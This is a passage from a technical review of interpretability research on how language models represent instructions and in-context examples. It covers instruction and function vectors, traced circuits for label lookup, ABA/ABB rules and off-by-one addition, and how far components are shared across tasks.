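At each layer, a path can bypass attention or go through one of H heads, and can then bypass the MLP or go through it, which makes 2(H + 1) options. In a model with 16 layers of 16 heads, this gives 34¹⁶ routes, or about 3 × 10²⁴. To make the search feasible, they followed each head back only to the position it attended to most, and in further runs to the top two or three positions. The contribution of a path P from input token T to the output scores is

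W_U P W_E T

where W_E turns the token into a vector, P is the product of the matrices along the path, and W_U turns the result into scores. They kept the paths that ranked the right answer among the top hundred or so tokens.

More of these paths usually started at the last token of the instruction than at any other token they examined. The question about flying was an exception. Its instruction stated the task in one sentence and asked for "yes" or "no" in the next, and most of the paths started at the full stop after the first sentence. The model had apparently formed a usable representation of the task as soon as it had been stated.

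The researchers then recorded how often each head took part in a high-ranking path from the end of the instruction. In the earliest layers, mostly the same heads were active for different tasks, while in later layers the active heads differed more from task to task. They concluded that a circuit common to all instructions builds the instruction vector, which then acts as a "circuit selector". They also concluded that base models already form this vector, but that it acts as a selector only after instruction tuning.

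### Does the instruction vector select a circuit?

The similarity table in the main part of the paper compares two settings of the method on the same task, so it can't be used to answer this question. The appendix compares different tasks, but only the antonym and comparative tasks, and only in the 1B models. It uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads active in both tasks divided by the number active in at least one. Each cell in the table below lists the results of following one, two and three positions per head, in that order. The SFT version has no three-position run.

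| Version of OLMo-2 1B | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.76, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.93, 1.00 | 0.71, 0.58, 0.81 |
| SFT | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.73, 0.75 |
| DPO | 0.91, 0.94, 0.97 | 0.29, 0.70, 0.68 | 0.50, 0.83, 0.77 |

The two tasks use nearly the same heads in the early layers, and they also share between half and five sixths of their active heads in the last six layers. If the instruction selects a circuit, the circuits it selects from overlap heavily. In the middle layers, following two positions instead of one raises the DPO model's similarity from 0.29 to 0.70, so the result there depends strongly on the method.

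The overlap could be unusually high because both tasks turn one adjective into another. Unrelated tasks might share fewer heads. But some of the difference could come from the wording of the instructions, and comparing two wordings of the antonym instruction would show how much.

The analysis also includes no intervention on the instruction vector, which supposedly selects the circuit. An experimenter could put the vector for comparatives into a prompt that asks for antonyms and trace the paths again. If the vector selects the circuit, the later heads on those paths should be the ones used for comparatives, and the answer for "small" should change from "large" to "smaller". If only the answer changed, the same heads would be doing both tasks but carrying different information.

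The evidence that instruction tuning introduces the selection is mixed. In layers 6–9, the base model used almost the same heads for both tasks when the method followed two or three positions, while the tuned versions used sets that differed more between the tasks. This fits the idea, but the last six layers show no consistent difference of this kind.

Results from Davidson and colleagues suggest otherwise. The base version of OLMo-2 7B averaged 82% accuracy with its five best instructions, compared with 84% for the final version, so it could already use simple instructions to determine its answers. They also transplanted instruction-based function vectors from tuned models into the corresponding base models. Accuracy in three of the base models rose nearly as high as in the tuned ones, but the Llama-3.2 models benefited little or not at all. These three models could therefore respond to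 a suitable vector, and tuning seems to have improved the vector that the model forms. In OLMo-2 7B, the vectors became more effective after SFT and again after DPO, but hardly changed in the final reinforcement learning stage.

This almost reverses the division of labour that Bigoulaeva and colleagues propose. The two groups extracted their vectors from different tokens and by different methods, so both may have described part of the process. But a base model that follows instructions correctly must already turn different instructions into different computations, so tuning can't be necessary for that.

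### Before the query or just in time

Bigoulaeva and colleagues call the processing of instructions *eager* because it happens before the model reads the query. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found a very different pattern for tasks taught by examples. Their prompts marked each query with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". In Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, they copied the residual stream from one of these formatting tokens to the same place in a zero-shot prompt.

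Copying the final colon, just before the answer, made the models do most of the 14 simple tasks. Copying any of the other formatting tokens almost never worked, yet a linear decoder could identify the task almost perfectly from nearly all of these tokens. A representation can therefore identify the task without being able to make the model do it, at least from its position in the prompt. Similarly, the 98% accuracy of the probes on instruction vectors doesn't show that those vectors can make the model do the task.

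The two findings are easier to reconcile than their names suggest. Examples and instructions rely on partly different heads, and an instruction has a clear end where the model can summarize it. The groups also used different measures. A patch that moves the right answer from 50th place to 8th raises the reciprocal rank by about 0.1, which would be one of the larger effects Bigoulaeva and colleagues found. Li and colleagues counted only correct answers, so the same patch would not change their results.

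They also ran a test that links the two patterns. They copied the activation at the colon after "Q", which comes before the query, into a zero-shot prompt. Copying it to the same colon had little effect, but copying it to the final colon partly restored the task. Usable information about the task was therefore present before the query, but it had to reach the position where the model produces the answer. A model may likewise store a summary at the end of an instruction, which attention heads later retrieve and turn into a function vector when the model has to answer. To test this, an experimenter could let the model process an instruction and query normally, but block attention from the last token to the instruction. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the model retrieves the information late, while little change would suggest that the query tokens had already absorbed it.

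One vector may not be enough to represent a long procedure. When a task required different operations on different words, the vector at the final colon usually represented only the first operation. Representations of the later operations formed at the commas in the answer, just before the model needed them. The model did continue correctly through a longer answer on some tasks that apply one operation to a whole list, so the number of words alone does not explain the limit.

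Two of the 14 simple tasks, both of which involved counting the items of one kind among three words, also transferred poorly, even after 32 examples. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks may require tracking intermediate results, which a vector from one token and one layer might not capture. In the running example, a vector could therefore transfer "reverse" or "shift" but fail to transfer a procedure that combines them.

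### What a selector can select

A "circuit selector" can produce new arrangements, even though the term suggests the selection account. A dial with 1,000 positions needs a stored circuit for each position. A panel of ten on-off switches allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and training only has to provide ten parts that work together. Some of those combinations may never have occurred in training.

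An instruction vector for "reverse the word, then shift the letters" might activate one complete mechanism for the double task, or one component of the vector might make certain heads read the letters in reverse order while another makes a later part replace each letter with the next. In both cases, the vector could make the model answer "qvd" for "cup" in a run without the instruction, and different instructions would share their early layers and differ in later ones. The transplant experiments and the head comparisons therefore do not distinguish stored circuits from new arrangements of parts. Gibson and colleagues' simplified network showed the same ambiguity, because its task vector also worked for rules that the network had not stored.

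Arithmetic with function vectors gives a more direct hint. A poster by Todd and colleagues illustrates it with the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first item, another is to copy the last, and a third is to give the capital of the first. They built a vector for a fourth task, the capital of the last item, from the other three:

v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

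The right answer is "Paris". The method worked to some extent, which suggests that the vectors represent the position and the operation partly separately. Although no prompt for the fourth task contributed to the sum, the model may already have had a stored circuit for that task, and the sum may have been close enough to the task's usual vector to activate it.

The same sum for the running example would be v(reverse) + v(shift) − v(copy). Even if this vector turned "cup" into "qvd", researchers would still need to ablate the letter-shifting heads to test whether the combined task depends on the same shifting part as the simple one. An unchanged answer would be inconclusive, because the model might have a backup part that also shifts letters.

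## Circuits traced for new rules taught by examples

Transplanting a vector can make a model do a task, but it doesn't show how the model does it. To learn that, researchers have to trace a circuit from the prompt to the answer. They have done this in pretrained models for three kinds of rule, all taught in the prompt through worked examples rather than a written instruction. Davidson and colleagues found that models rely mostly on different heads for examples and for written instructions, so a model may use different circuits when a user writes "reverse the word, then shift the letters".

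Depending on the case, the prompt may give a made-up label a meaning, set a pattern of repetition among arbitrary words, or add an unexpected step after ordinary addition.

### Labels as slots in a memory

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models a list of sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label such as "foo" or "bar", and then a new sentence to label. The labels are meaningless, so the model has to work out from the examples which kind of sentence each one stands for. Their main model was the base version of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each, and they repeated much of the work on SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their account covers two labels and up to twelve examples, and explicitly excludes instructions, long-form tasks and choices among many classes.

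One of their prompts has four examples. Sentences about an omelette and about pancakes have the label "foo", while words of praise for a film and for something good to read have the label "bar". The examples come in the order foo, bar, bar, foo. The last line is about a steak and ends with an arrow, so the right answer is "foo". Applied to this prompt, the account of Qwen3-4B runs as follows:

1. In layers 1–9, sixteen *duplicate-token heads* compare each label with earlier ones and mark the second "bar" and the second "foo" as repeats.
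2. In layers 10–23, about twenty *writer heads* attend from each label back to its sentence and add the sentence's class to the residual stream at the label. Each "foo" position now also contains "food", and each "bar" position "praise".
3. At the final arrow, in layers 20–23, some heads collect the repeat marks from the labels, and two others supply the class of the steak sentence.
4. In the upper layers, about ninety *reader heads* compare this class with the class stored at each label. They favour the two labels stored with "food" and copy "foo" to the arrow.
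5. About two dozen heads in layers 22–34, which Gao and Gao call *brakes*, lower the score of the most recent label. In this prompt that label is "foo", so they count against the right answer.
6. In the last six layers, *copier heads* and MLPs turn much of what the readers have gathered into scores for the next token.

Each label position therefore works like an entry in the lookup tables of the hand-built interpreters. Its *key* is the class of the sentence, and its *value* is the label's identity. Attention heads learned in training write these entries from the prompt and read them.

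The brakes correct a bias in the readers, which attend more to labels near the end of the prompt. Without the brakes, the model tends to prefer whichever label came last.

### Separating the keys from the values

Gao and Gao measured the *margin*, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 nats means the right label is about seven times as likely as the other. They built pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one place, then copied activations from one prompt into the other.

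To locate the values, they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which changed Qwen's margin by −7.18 nats. They then copied only part of the information at the label positions. For the eight readers with the sharpest attention, copying the values changed the margin by −2.16, while copying the keys changed it by +0.56, in the wrong direction.

To locate the keys, they kept the labels and replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class. The margin fell by 2.87. This time, copying the same eight readers' keys lowered it by 0.55, and copying their values raised it by 0.10. As a control, they swapped in a different sentence of the same class and length. The margin hardly changed (+0.08), and no patch from that prompt moved it by more than 0.06. So the answer depends on the sentence's class rather than its wording.

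One of their patches copied both keys and values at the label positions in every layer and reproduced the full −7.18. Gao and Gao prove that this has to happen in any transformer, even one with random weights, so the result is not evidence about this model. The two prompts differ only at the label positions, so once everything read from those positions comes from the other prompt, every other position must compute what it computed in that prompt. Only patches restricted to certain layers, or to keys or values alone, can locate the information.

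They also compared each group of heads with randomly chosen heads from the same layers, and tested groups on prompts that hadn't been used to choose them. Removing the top twenty readers caused a drop of 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads made almost no difference. Removing 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads.

Removing the most important reader causes a loss of only 0.09 nats. Gao and Gao found that no head adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. The readers must also carry partly different information, because a few amplified ones could not fully replace the rest. When the researchers removed seventeen of the twenty readers and multiplied the output of the other three by four, they recovered only part of the loss.

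### From the readers to the answer in three models

To test the connection between the readers and the answer, Gao and Gao flipped the class of one example in a prompt, then copied only the top twenty readers' outputs from the flipped run into the original run. In Qwen, this produced 60% of the flip's effect on the margin. They then repeated the patch while holding the inputs of the later attention and MLP layers fixed, so that the readers could affect the answer only directly. The table gives the changes in margin for prompts with rare made-up words as labels.

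| Change in margin (nats) | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class flip | −1.80 | −2.05 | −1.92 |
| Outputs of twenty readers only | −1.08 | −2.16 | −0.86 |
| The same, with later layers' inputs held fixed | −0.39 | −0.79 | −1.09 |

The 60% figure is specific to Qwen. The readers account for the whole effect in SmolLM3 and a little under half of it in Llama. In Qwen and SmolLM3, about two thirds of the readers' contribution passes through later layers, while Llama's readers affect the output directly.

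The main roles recur in all three models, but different heads perform them. In Qwen, two heads account for 40% of the effect of changing the final sentence's class, while in SmolLM3 and Llama the effect is spread over many heads. Gao and Gao counted a link as replicated if the intervention's effect had the same sign and clearly exceeded its control, regardless of size. This is a reasonable but loose standard for "the same algorithm", since some effects differed by a factor of three.

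They also tested whether the heads they had named were enough. They kept 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads at the final arrow, along with the late MLPs, and replaced the output of all other heads there with their output on a similar prompt. The margin was higher than in the full model. The circuit is therefore enough to read the memory, but the excluded heads also matter, because together they lower the margin. The test doesn't show how the model writes the memory, because the label positions ran as normal.

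### When the model reads the memory

With one example per class, Qwen retrieves the right label about 20% of the time. This rises to 60–80% with two examples per class and 96% with six. Gao and Gao trace this increase to a *gate*, a signal at the final arrow that depends on whether any label in the prompt has appeared twice.

If the second "foo" and the second "bar" in the steak prompt become "baz" and "vex", no label repeats. The strongest readers can then put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt. One reader gave that token 21% of its attention on average when labels repeated, and 91% when they did not. A head still has to put its attention somewhere when it has nothing to retrieve, and researchers call a position that receives this spare attention an *attention sink*.

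The gate works mainly by lowering the sink's score. Suppose a prompt has N labels, of which n match the class of the new sentence. If a label that does not match has a score of 0, the share of a reader's attention that goes to the matching labels is

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + R + e^S)

where L is the score of a matching label, S is the score of the sink, and R is the contribution of all other positions. Suppose that two of four labels match, L is 2, R is negligible and e^S is 60. The matching labels then get 19% of the attention. If the gate lowers S by 2, e^S drops to about 8 and their share rises to 59%. In three of Qwen's strongest readers, adding the gate signal lowered the sink's score relative to the matching labels by between 1.75 and 3.65.

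With constants fitted to each head, the formula predicted the attention of 127 of 140 heads in Qwen to within 0.1. It failed on longer prompts, where it overestimated the attention to matching labels in more than 90% of heads. Each head seems to give a nearly fixed total amount of attention to the matching labels, so extra examples only split that total among more labels.

A gate is useful because most text contains no list of examples, so a model that copied a label after every arrow would usually be wrong. Gao and Gao tested this explanation by training small transformers on a similar task. The networks learned to retrieve labels but formed no gate when the examples always determined the answer. A gate formed in all four networks that learned the task when labels that never repeated gave no clue to the answer.

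The pairing of "foo" with food is new to the model, but the model always labels an input by finding an example of the same class and copying that example's label. This resembles an interpreter with a single instruction, or a stored routine that takes its data from the examples. The experiments provide no evidence that the prompt connects the parts in a new order.

The memory also accepts only some kinds of class. Gao and Gao could not get the model to label words by their third letter, or by whether they had an odd or even number of letters, however many examples they gave. When they wrote a usable class signal into the activations by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. They had done the classification themselves, but the readers could use a key that the model had failed to produce. So a new rule can fail because one part of the circuit receives no suitable input, even when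 the rest works.

### Roles instead of words

The ABA and ABB rules from Li and Webb's small-model experiments, in which the third word repeats the first or the second, have also served as a test for pretrained models. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama3-70B, which got 95% of such prompts right after two examples. They describe a circuit of three stages:

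- In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* attend from the third word of each example to the word it repeats. They record whether that word came first (role A) or second (role B).
- In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* attend from the end of the prompt to the third word of each example and predict which role comes next.
- In the later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word with that role in the unfinished example and copy it.

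To test whether a head carries a role and not just a word, Yang and colleagues compared prompts such as "cup dog cup, sun pen" and "dog cup cup, pen sun" (shown here with one example instead of two). In both, the example ends with "cup" and the right answer is "sun", but "sun" has role A in the first prompt, which follows the pattern ABA, and role B in the second, which follows ABB. Copying a head's output from the second prompt into the first should change nothing if the head carries only the word. If it carries the role, the model should now answer with the role B word in "sun pen", which is "pen". The early and middle heads passed this test.

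In the test of the retrieval heads, the rule stayed the same but the two words of the unfinished example were swapped, so that the answers differed. Copying the output of the late heads then changed the answer to the other word, as expected if these heads carry the word itself.

Removing the highest-scoring heads of any stage quickly brought the probability of the right answer close to zero. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same effect. Each test used only 20 prompts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the roles are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups of heads still contain some information about the particular words.

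The symbolic induction heads are mostly different from ordinary induction heads, as scores for the two types correlate at only 0.13. The symbolic induction scores correlate at 0.82 with the scores used to find function-vector heads, so in this task a function vector may be largely a prediction about which role comes next.

### A circuit that works before the model succeeds

Llama3-70B does so well after two examples that testing it shows little about how more examples help. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, therefore looked for the same stages in three smaller models. Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule 17% of the time after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten. Most of the leading heads were the same after one example as after ten, but their effects grew, eightfold for the strongest induction head on the ABB rule. In Qwen 3-4B, the order of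 the leading heads changed more.

Wessel then recorded the outputs of the circuit's heads on prompts with ten examples and copied them into prompts with one example or none. In Gemma 2-2B, this raised accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88% with one example, and from 1% to 56% with none. Copying outputs from the same number of random heads outside the circuit did not help. The table gives the ABA results for all three models. The "induction heads only" columns come from a separate test, in which the ten-example prompt followed the same rule but used entirely different words.

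| Model | No examples | All stages copied | Induction heads only | One example | All stages copied | Induction heads only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 1% | 56% | 23% | 17% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3% | 72% | 39% | 60% | 95% | 83% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 0% | 44% | 1% | 27% | 96% | 56% |

Some of the improvement from copying all the stages may come from inserting the answer itself, because doing so also overwrites the retrieval heads with outputs from a run that had already found the answer, and both prompts end with the same two words. The highest figures are therefore not the best evidence that the circuit was ready to work. Wessel points out that copying the retrieval heads alone gave only 18% in Gemma with no examples, which cannot account for all of the 56%. With one example, though, it gave 67%.

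The test with different words is stricter because those activations can carry the rule but not the answer, so the model's own retrieval heads have to find the right word. Accuracy rose from 1% to 23% in Gemma and from 3% to 39% in Llama, which shows that these heads could use the rule before the prompt contained any examples. In Qwen, the test failed on ABA, but accuracy on ABB rose from 3% to 27%.

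Wessel also built a function vector for each rule in Gemma and added it to prompts without examples. Accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 86%. Ablating the induction heads as well reduced it to 65%, and ablating the retrieval heads instead reduced it to 13%. The vector therefore replaces much of the induction stage but still depends on the retrieval heads. Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get these results, because at its natural strength it raised accuracy only to 2%. The experiment therefore shows what the later heads can respond to, but doesn't show how strong a signal they normally receive.

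### Amplification or assembly

Wessel concludes that the examples are input to an existing computation and do not specify a new one for the model to construct. The experiments support this insofar as the heads, and at least some of the connections between them, are in place before any example appears. But that would also be true of a circuit assembled from the prompt, because its parts have to exist in the weights beforehand. The two explanations differ on whether the stages had already worked together in this way during training.

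The models had probably learned the ABA and ABB rules during training, even though the words in the test are arbitrary. Ordinary text is full of ABA phrases such as "day by day", and learning such patterns helps a model predict text. The simpler explanation is therefore that the prompt amplifies a stored circuit rather than builds a new one, although nobody has checked the training data.

Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, a shorter companion abstract, calls the same machinery "compositional". The three stages build on one another, but showing that they can be recombined would require finding one that also works with a different stage. In one of Wessel's additional experiments, Gemma 2-2B had to complete letter sequences, for example by changing "d e f" the way "a b c" had changed to "a b d". The leading induction head and the leading retrieval head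 were the same as for ABA and ABB, but mostly different heads did the abstraction. The later stages may therefore accept input from more than one kind of first stage. Wessel did not test this directly by copying activations between the two tasks, and analyzed the letter task's circuit only in Gemma.

A comparison with the label memory supports the same conclusion. Three of the five strongest readers that Gao and Gao list in Qwen3-4B are also among the five retrieval heads that Wessel ranks highest in that model after one example. Two random sets of five from 1,152 heads would rarely share even one. Both tasks involve finding a matching item in the prompt and copying a token, so the same heads may do this for both. After ten examples, though, only one of the three is still in Wessel's top five.

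Other tasks seem to need different connections. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how information moves between prompt positions in Gemma-2 2B on five tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. In the simplest circuit they tried, each example's input sends information only to that example's output, and the final position collects information from all the outputs and the query. To test this circuit, they replaced the information on all connections outside it with information from a prompt of random words.

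This circuit recovered at least 85% of the model's normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalisation and country capitals. On those two tasks, the model also needed connections between examples, through which earlier examples affect how it represents later ones. With these connections added and ten examples in the prompt, the circuits recovered at least 90% of normal accuracy on every task.

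So even simple tasks don't all share one minimal set of connections for learning from examples. This does not show that the model assembles a new circuit for each task, because all five tasks are familiar and the same heads could use different connections between positions depending on the prompt.

### One more than the sum

A better test of assembly is a task that adds an unusual step to a familiar one, because an experimenter can try to remove one step and leave the other. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) used *off-by-one addition*, in which the model sees "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and should then complete "3+3=" with 7. Six models from different developers all learned to do this at least some of the time, and did better with more examples. In this test the right answer never appeared among the examples' answers, so the models could not copy it.

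Ye and colleagues traced the circuit in Gemma-2 9B with *path patching*. This works like activation patching, except that the replaced activation can affect only one chosen destination, such as the output or a particular head. It therefore tests a connection instead of a whole component. They compared each off-by-one prompt with the same prompt for ordinary addition and found 18 important heads, out of 672, in three groups:

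- Eight *previous-token heads* attend from each example's answer to the equals sign just before it. At the equals sign the model expects the ordinary sum, such as 2, but the answer is 3. These heads appear to record the difference at the position of the answer.
- Six *function-induction heads* attend from the final equals sign to the answers in the examples. They retrieve the difference and apply it to the new sum.
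- Four *consolidation heads* in the last layers seem to weigh the ordinary answer against the shifted one. Ye and colleagues are least sure about these.

The first two groups work together much like the two heads of an ordinary induction circuit. An induction head retrieves a token, but this circuit retrieves a change to make to a number, so Ye and colleagues call it *function induction*.

With 16 examples, the intact model got 86% of the off-by-one problems right. In the main experiment, Ye and colleagues ablated the six function-induction heads by replacing their outputs with those from the ordinary-addition prompt. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Ablating six random heads had little effect. The replacement outputs might themselves have pushed the model towards the ordinary sum, but setting the six heads' outputs to zero gave the same result.

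The assembly account predicts this pattern, which is like a model answering "puc" when the correct answer is "qvd". A single circuit for the whole of off-by-one addition would more likely have failed in a less orderly way. Ye and colleagues also estimated what the model would answer at each layer. The estimates for the two kinds of prompt began to diverge clearly only after layer 25 of 42, which fits the idea that the model does ordinary addition first and applies the shift later.

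None of the six heads performs the whole shift. The researchers added each head's output to a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. One head raised the score of the next number up, and another raised the scores of all larger digits. Three weaker heads also contributed, one by lowering the score of the number itself and another by lowering the score of the number below it. Together the nine heads made 4 more likely than 3. When the examples were off by two or by a negative number, the output of some heads changed to match, so the examples determine how far the group shifts the answer.

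Ye and colleagues report that the circuit is incomplete, with its 18 heads recovering 78.4% of the full model's behaviour. They measured this by subtracting the shifted answer's score from the ordinary answer's score. In the full model, the difference fell from 7.17 on ordinary prompts to −1.26 on off-by-one prompts. With only the circuit active, it was 0.56 on off-by-one prompts, so on average the circuit still slightly favoured the ordinary sum. Adding six more heads raised the recovery to 89%, which is just enough to favour the shifted answer. The researchers did not trace the MLPs, although their early experiments indicated that these also matter.

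### The same heads in other tasks

Ye and colleagues then ablated the six heads in tasks other than those used to find them. One was off-by-two addition. In another, the model answered multiple-choice questions but had to give the letter after the correct one, so that B became C. A third was the Caesar cipher, the letter-shifting half of the running example, which they limited to single letters because Gemma-2 9B did poorly on longer strings.

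In every task, the ablation made the model much worse at the shifted version and more likely to give the unshifted answer. Outside arithmetic, the model still had some accuracy, with 12% on the shifted multiple-choice questions and 36% on a cipher with a two-place shift. Both figures fell to almost zero when the researchers also ablated the three weaker heads, so those three may specialise in letters.

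The same few heads contribute the shift whether the first step is adding two numbers, answering a history question or reading a letter. This is stronger evidence for assembly than the addition results alone, because training is unlikely to have produced a complete circuit for shifted history questions.

But the shifting part works for only some distances. In the cipher, Gemma-2 9B did reasonably well with shifts of one or two places in either direction, and of three or thirteen places forwards, but poorly with the others. A shift of thirteen is a cipher called ROT13, which is common on the internet, so familiarity probably explains why the model managed thirteen places but not twelve. A general part for shifting letters would work for any distance, but this one seems to depend on which distances were in the training data, even though it can be attached to different first steps.

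Ye and colleagues studied only two-step tasks in which the second step is some kind of shift, and they do not claim that one mechanism handles every function. Other second steps might use the same heads, or each might have its own specialised circuit. They also did not test whether the heads respond to a written instruction such as "add one to every answer".

### Errors in base 8

Addition in base 8 tests whether the same heads can apply a change only when it is needed. When the unit digits add up to less than eight, the answer has the same digits as in base 10. When they add up to eight or more, the base-8 answer, read as an ordinary number, is two higher than the base-10 answer, as long as it has only two digits. A model could therefore add in base 10 and then add two, but it would have to work out from the examples when to do so.

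Ye and colleagues gave Gemma-2 9B 100 problems of each type, with 32 examples in each prompt:

| Unit digits add up to | Example in base 8 | Same sum in base 10 | Correct answers | Answers left as in base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60 + 16 = 76 | 76 | 93 | 93 |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 = 50 | 48 | 16 | 68 |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 = 43 | 41 | 14 | 83 |

The model usually kept the base-10 answer when it should have changed it, and in seven cases it changed an answer that was already right. It seems to have learned that a shift is sometimes necessary, but not when. Ye and colleagues suggest that the task requires inferring both the shift and the condition for applying it from the examples, which Gemma-2 9B may be unable to do.

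A single accuracy figure would have hidden this. Of the 64 possible pairs of unit digits in base 8, 36 add up to seven or less, so a model that ignored the examples and always answered in base 10 would get more than half of these problems right. Wu and colleagues' earlier finding that models could often add in base 8 is therefore compatible with this kind of shortcut, although they tested different models.

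Ye and colleagues saw another misleading success when they trained a small transformer on prompts for ordinary addition and off-by-two addition. It then got 76% of off-by-one problems right without having been trained on any. It had not learned to infer the rule, since it scored only 16% and 11% on its two training tasks. Apparently it had settled on an answer halfway between the ones those tasks called for.

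When Ye and colleagues ablated the six heads in Gemma-2 9B, the model gave the base-10 answer to all 300 problems, so the heads are responsible for the changes the model makes to that answer. But the ablation would have had the same result if the model had applied the shift in exactly the right cases. We can tell only from the errors that the model lacked the condition for applying the shift. To test reuse, researchers therefore need to check which cases a shared part gets right, as well as whether the task depends on it.

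## Whether different tasks share the same components

The six heads that add the extra step in off-by-one addition also shift letters and multiple-choice answers, but all these tasks end with the same kind of step. Researchers also compare circuits for tasks that look unrelated, and for the same task worded differently, to find out how general a model's parts are. If every task had its own components, a prompt could only select among stored circuits. Shared components make assembly possible, but finding them doesn't prove that a prompt can join them in a new arrangement.

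### Names and colours

Merullo and colleagues compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. In *indirect-object identification*, the model reads that Anna and Ben went to a shop and that Ben gave a book to someone, and must name Anna as the recipient. In the *coloured objects* task, the prompt gives a solved example, then describes three objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one.

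In the name task, some heads detect that "Ben" has appeared twice. *Inhibition heads* pass on a signal to avoid the repeated name, and *mover heads* copy the name that remains. A *negative mover head* also lowers the score of the repeated name. In the colour task, mostly the same early heads detect that "pencil" has appeared twice, and mostly the same mover heads copy its colour. Between these two steps, *content gatherer heads* carry information about the question to the end of the prompt.

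The most important 2% of heads for the two tasks totalled 32, and 25 of them (78%) belonged to both circuits. Only the name task used the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, and only the colour task used the three content gatherer heads.

GPT-2 Medium always preferred the right name, but it got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. It always chose one of the three colours on the table, so guessing would have given about 33%. The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, so their signal did not help. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

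This figure proves little by itself, because the researchers had specified which colours were wrong when they intervened on the heads. The effect on the mover heads is more informative. They attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit, so the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads works for colours as well as names. These parts can therefore work together in a task where they normally don't, but the researchers had to supply the right input because the prompt alone was not enough.

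Merullo and colleagues chose these tasks because they suspected that both needed similar processes, so the 78% is also not an estimate of how much any two tasks share. In both tasks, the model uses a repeated word to decide which earlier word to copy. They contrast this with a circuit for comparing numbers that other researchers found in GPT-2 Small, which has almost nothing in common with the name circuit.

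Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, compared prompts that look less alike. They first gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C and selected eight heads through which the number of each letter influenced the model's preference for "yes" or "no". They then ablated these heads in a task where the model read sixteen short reports, each saying that an item was open or closed, and answered whether one state had more support than the other. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The heads clearly matter in both tasks, but both require a choice between "yes" and "no", so some of the heads may affect that choice without weighing evidence.

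### One task, several circuits

Even a single task may have more than one circuit. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) re-examined indirect-object identification using 3,000 prompts that combined 15 wordings with two orders of the names. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt that a model answered correctly. Their method works backwards from the answer and, for each attention head it reaches, finds the signals in the residual stream that made the head attend where it did.

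They found no single circuit for the task in any of their three models. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied mainly with the wording, such as whether the people were "working at" a place or "commuting to" it. In Gemma-2 2B, neither factor cleanly separated the circuits.

The two groups in GPT-2 Small show that a part can keep its role while the prompt changes what feeds into it. If the prompt mentions Jack and Kelly and then Jack gives something away, the answer is Kelly, the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a later head uses this mark to find the name and copy it. If Kelly is the giver instead, the answer is Jack, the first name, so the mark doesn't help. The same later head still copies the name, but it finds it through more general cues about repeated structures in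 the text.

The descriptions of these signals are provisional. A language model wrote them after seeing text in which each signal was strong. A test then checked whether each description fitted such text better than random text. The descriptions passed for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

Franco and colleagues argue that prompts fall into families with similar circuits, so tracing the circuit for one prompt can reveal something about others in its family. They represent each family by its most typical circuit, the one with the smallest average distance from the others.

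The differences between families also depend on the level of detail compared. Franco and colleagues found clearer groups when they compared the exact signals on each connection than when they compared only the components or the connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared copying circuits that also looked different but were largely interchangeable. If the circuit from one family of names prompts also worked on another family's prompts, the families would be variants of one mechanism.

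### Addition with numbers, months and hours

Arithmetic is a good test of whether tasks share components because the same sum can appear in many forms. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?"

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 to 8, since August is the eighth month, and converting the sum, 14, into February. Earlier research had shown that language models represent the months as points on a circle, so the model might instead have found the answer by moving six places round it.

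The model represents each number as a position on several circles at once. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at the angle

2πn / T

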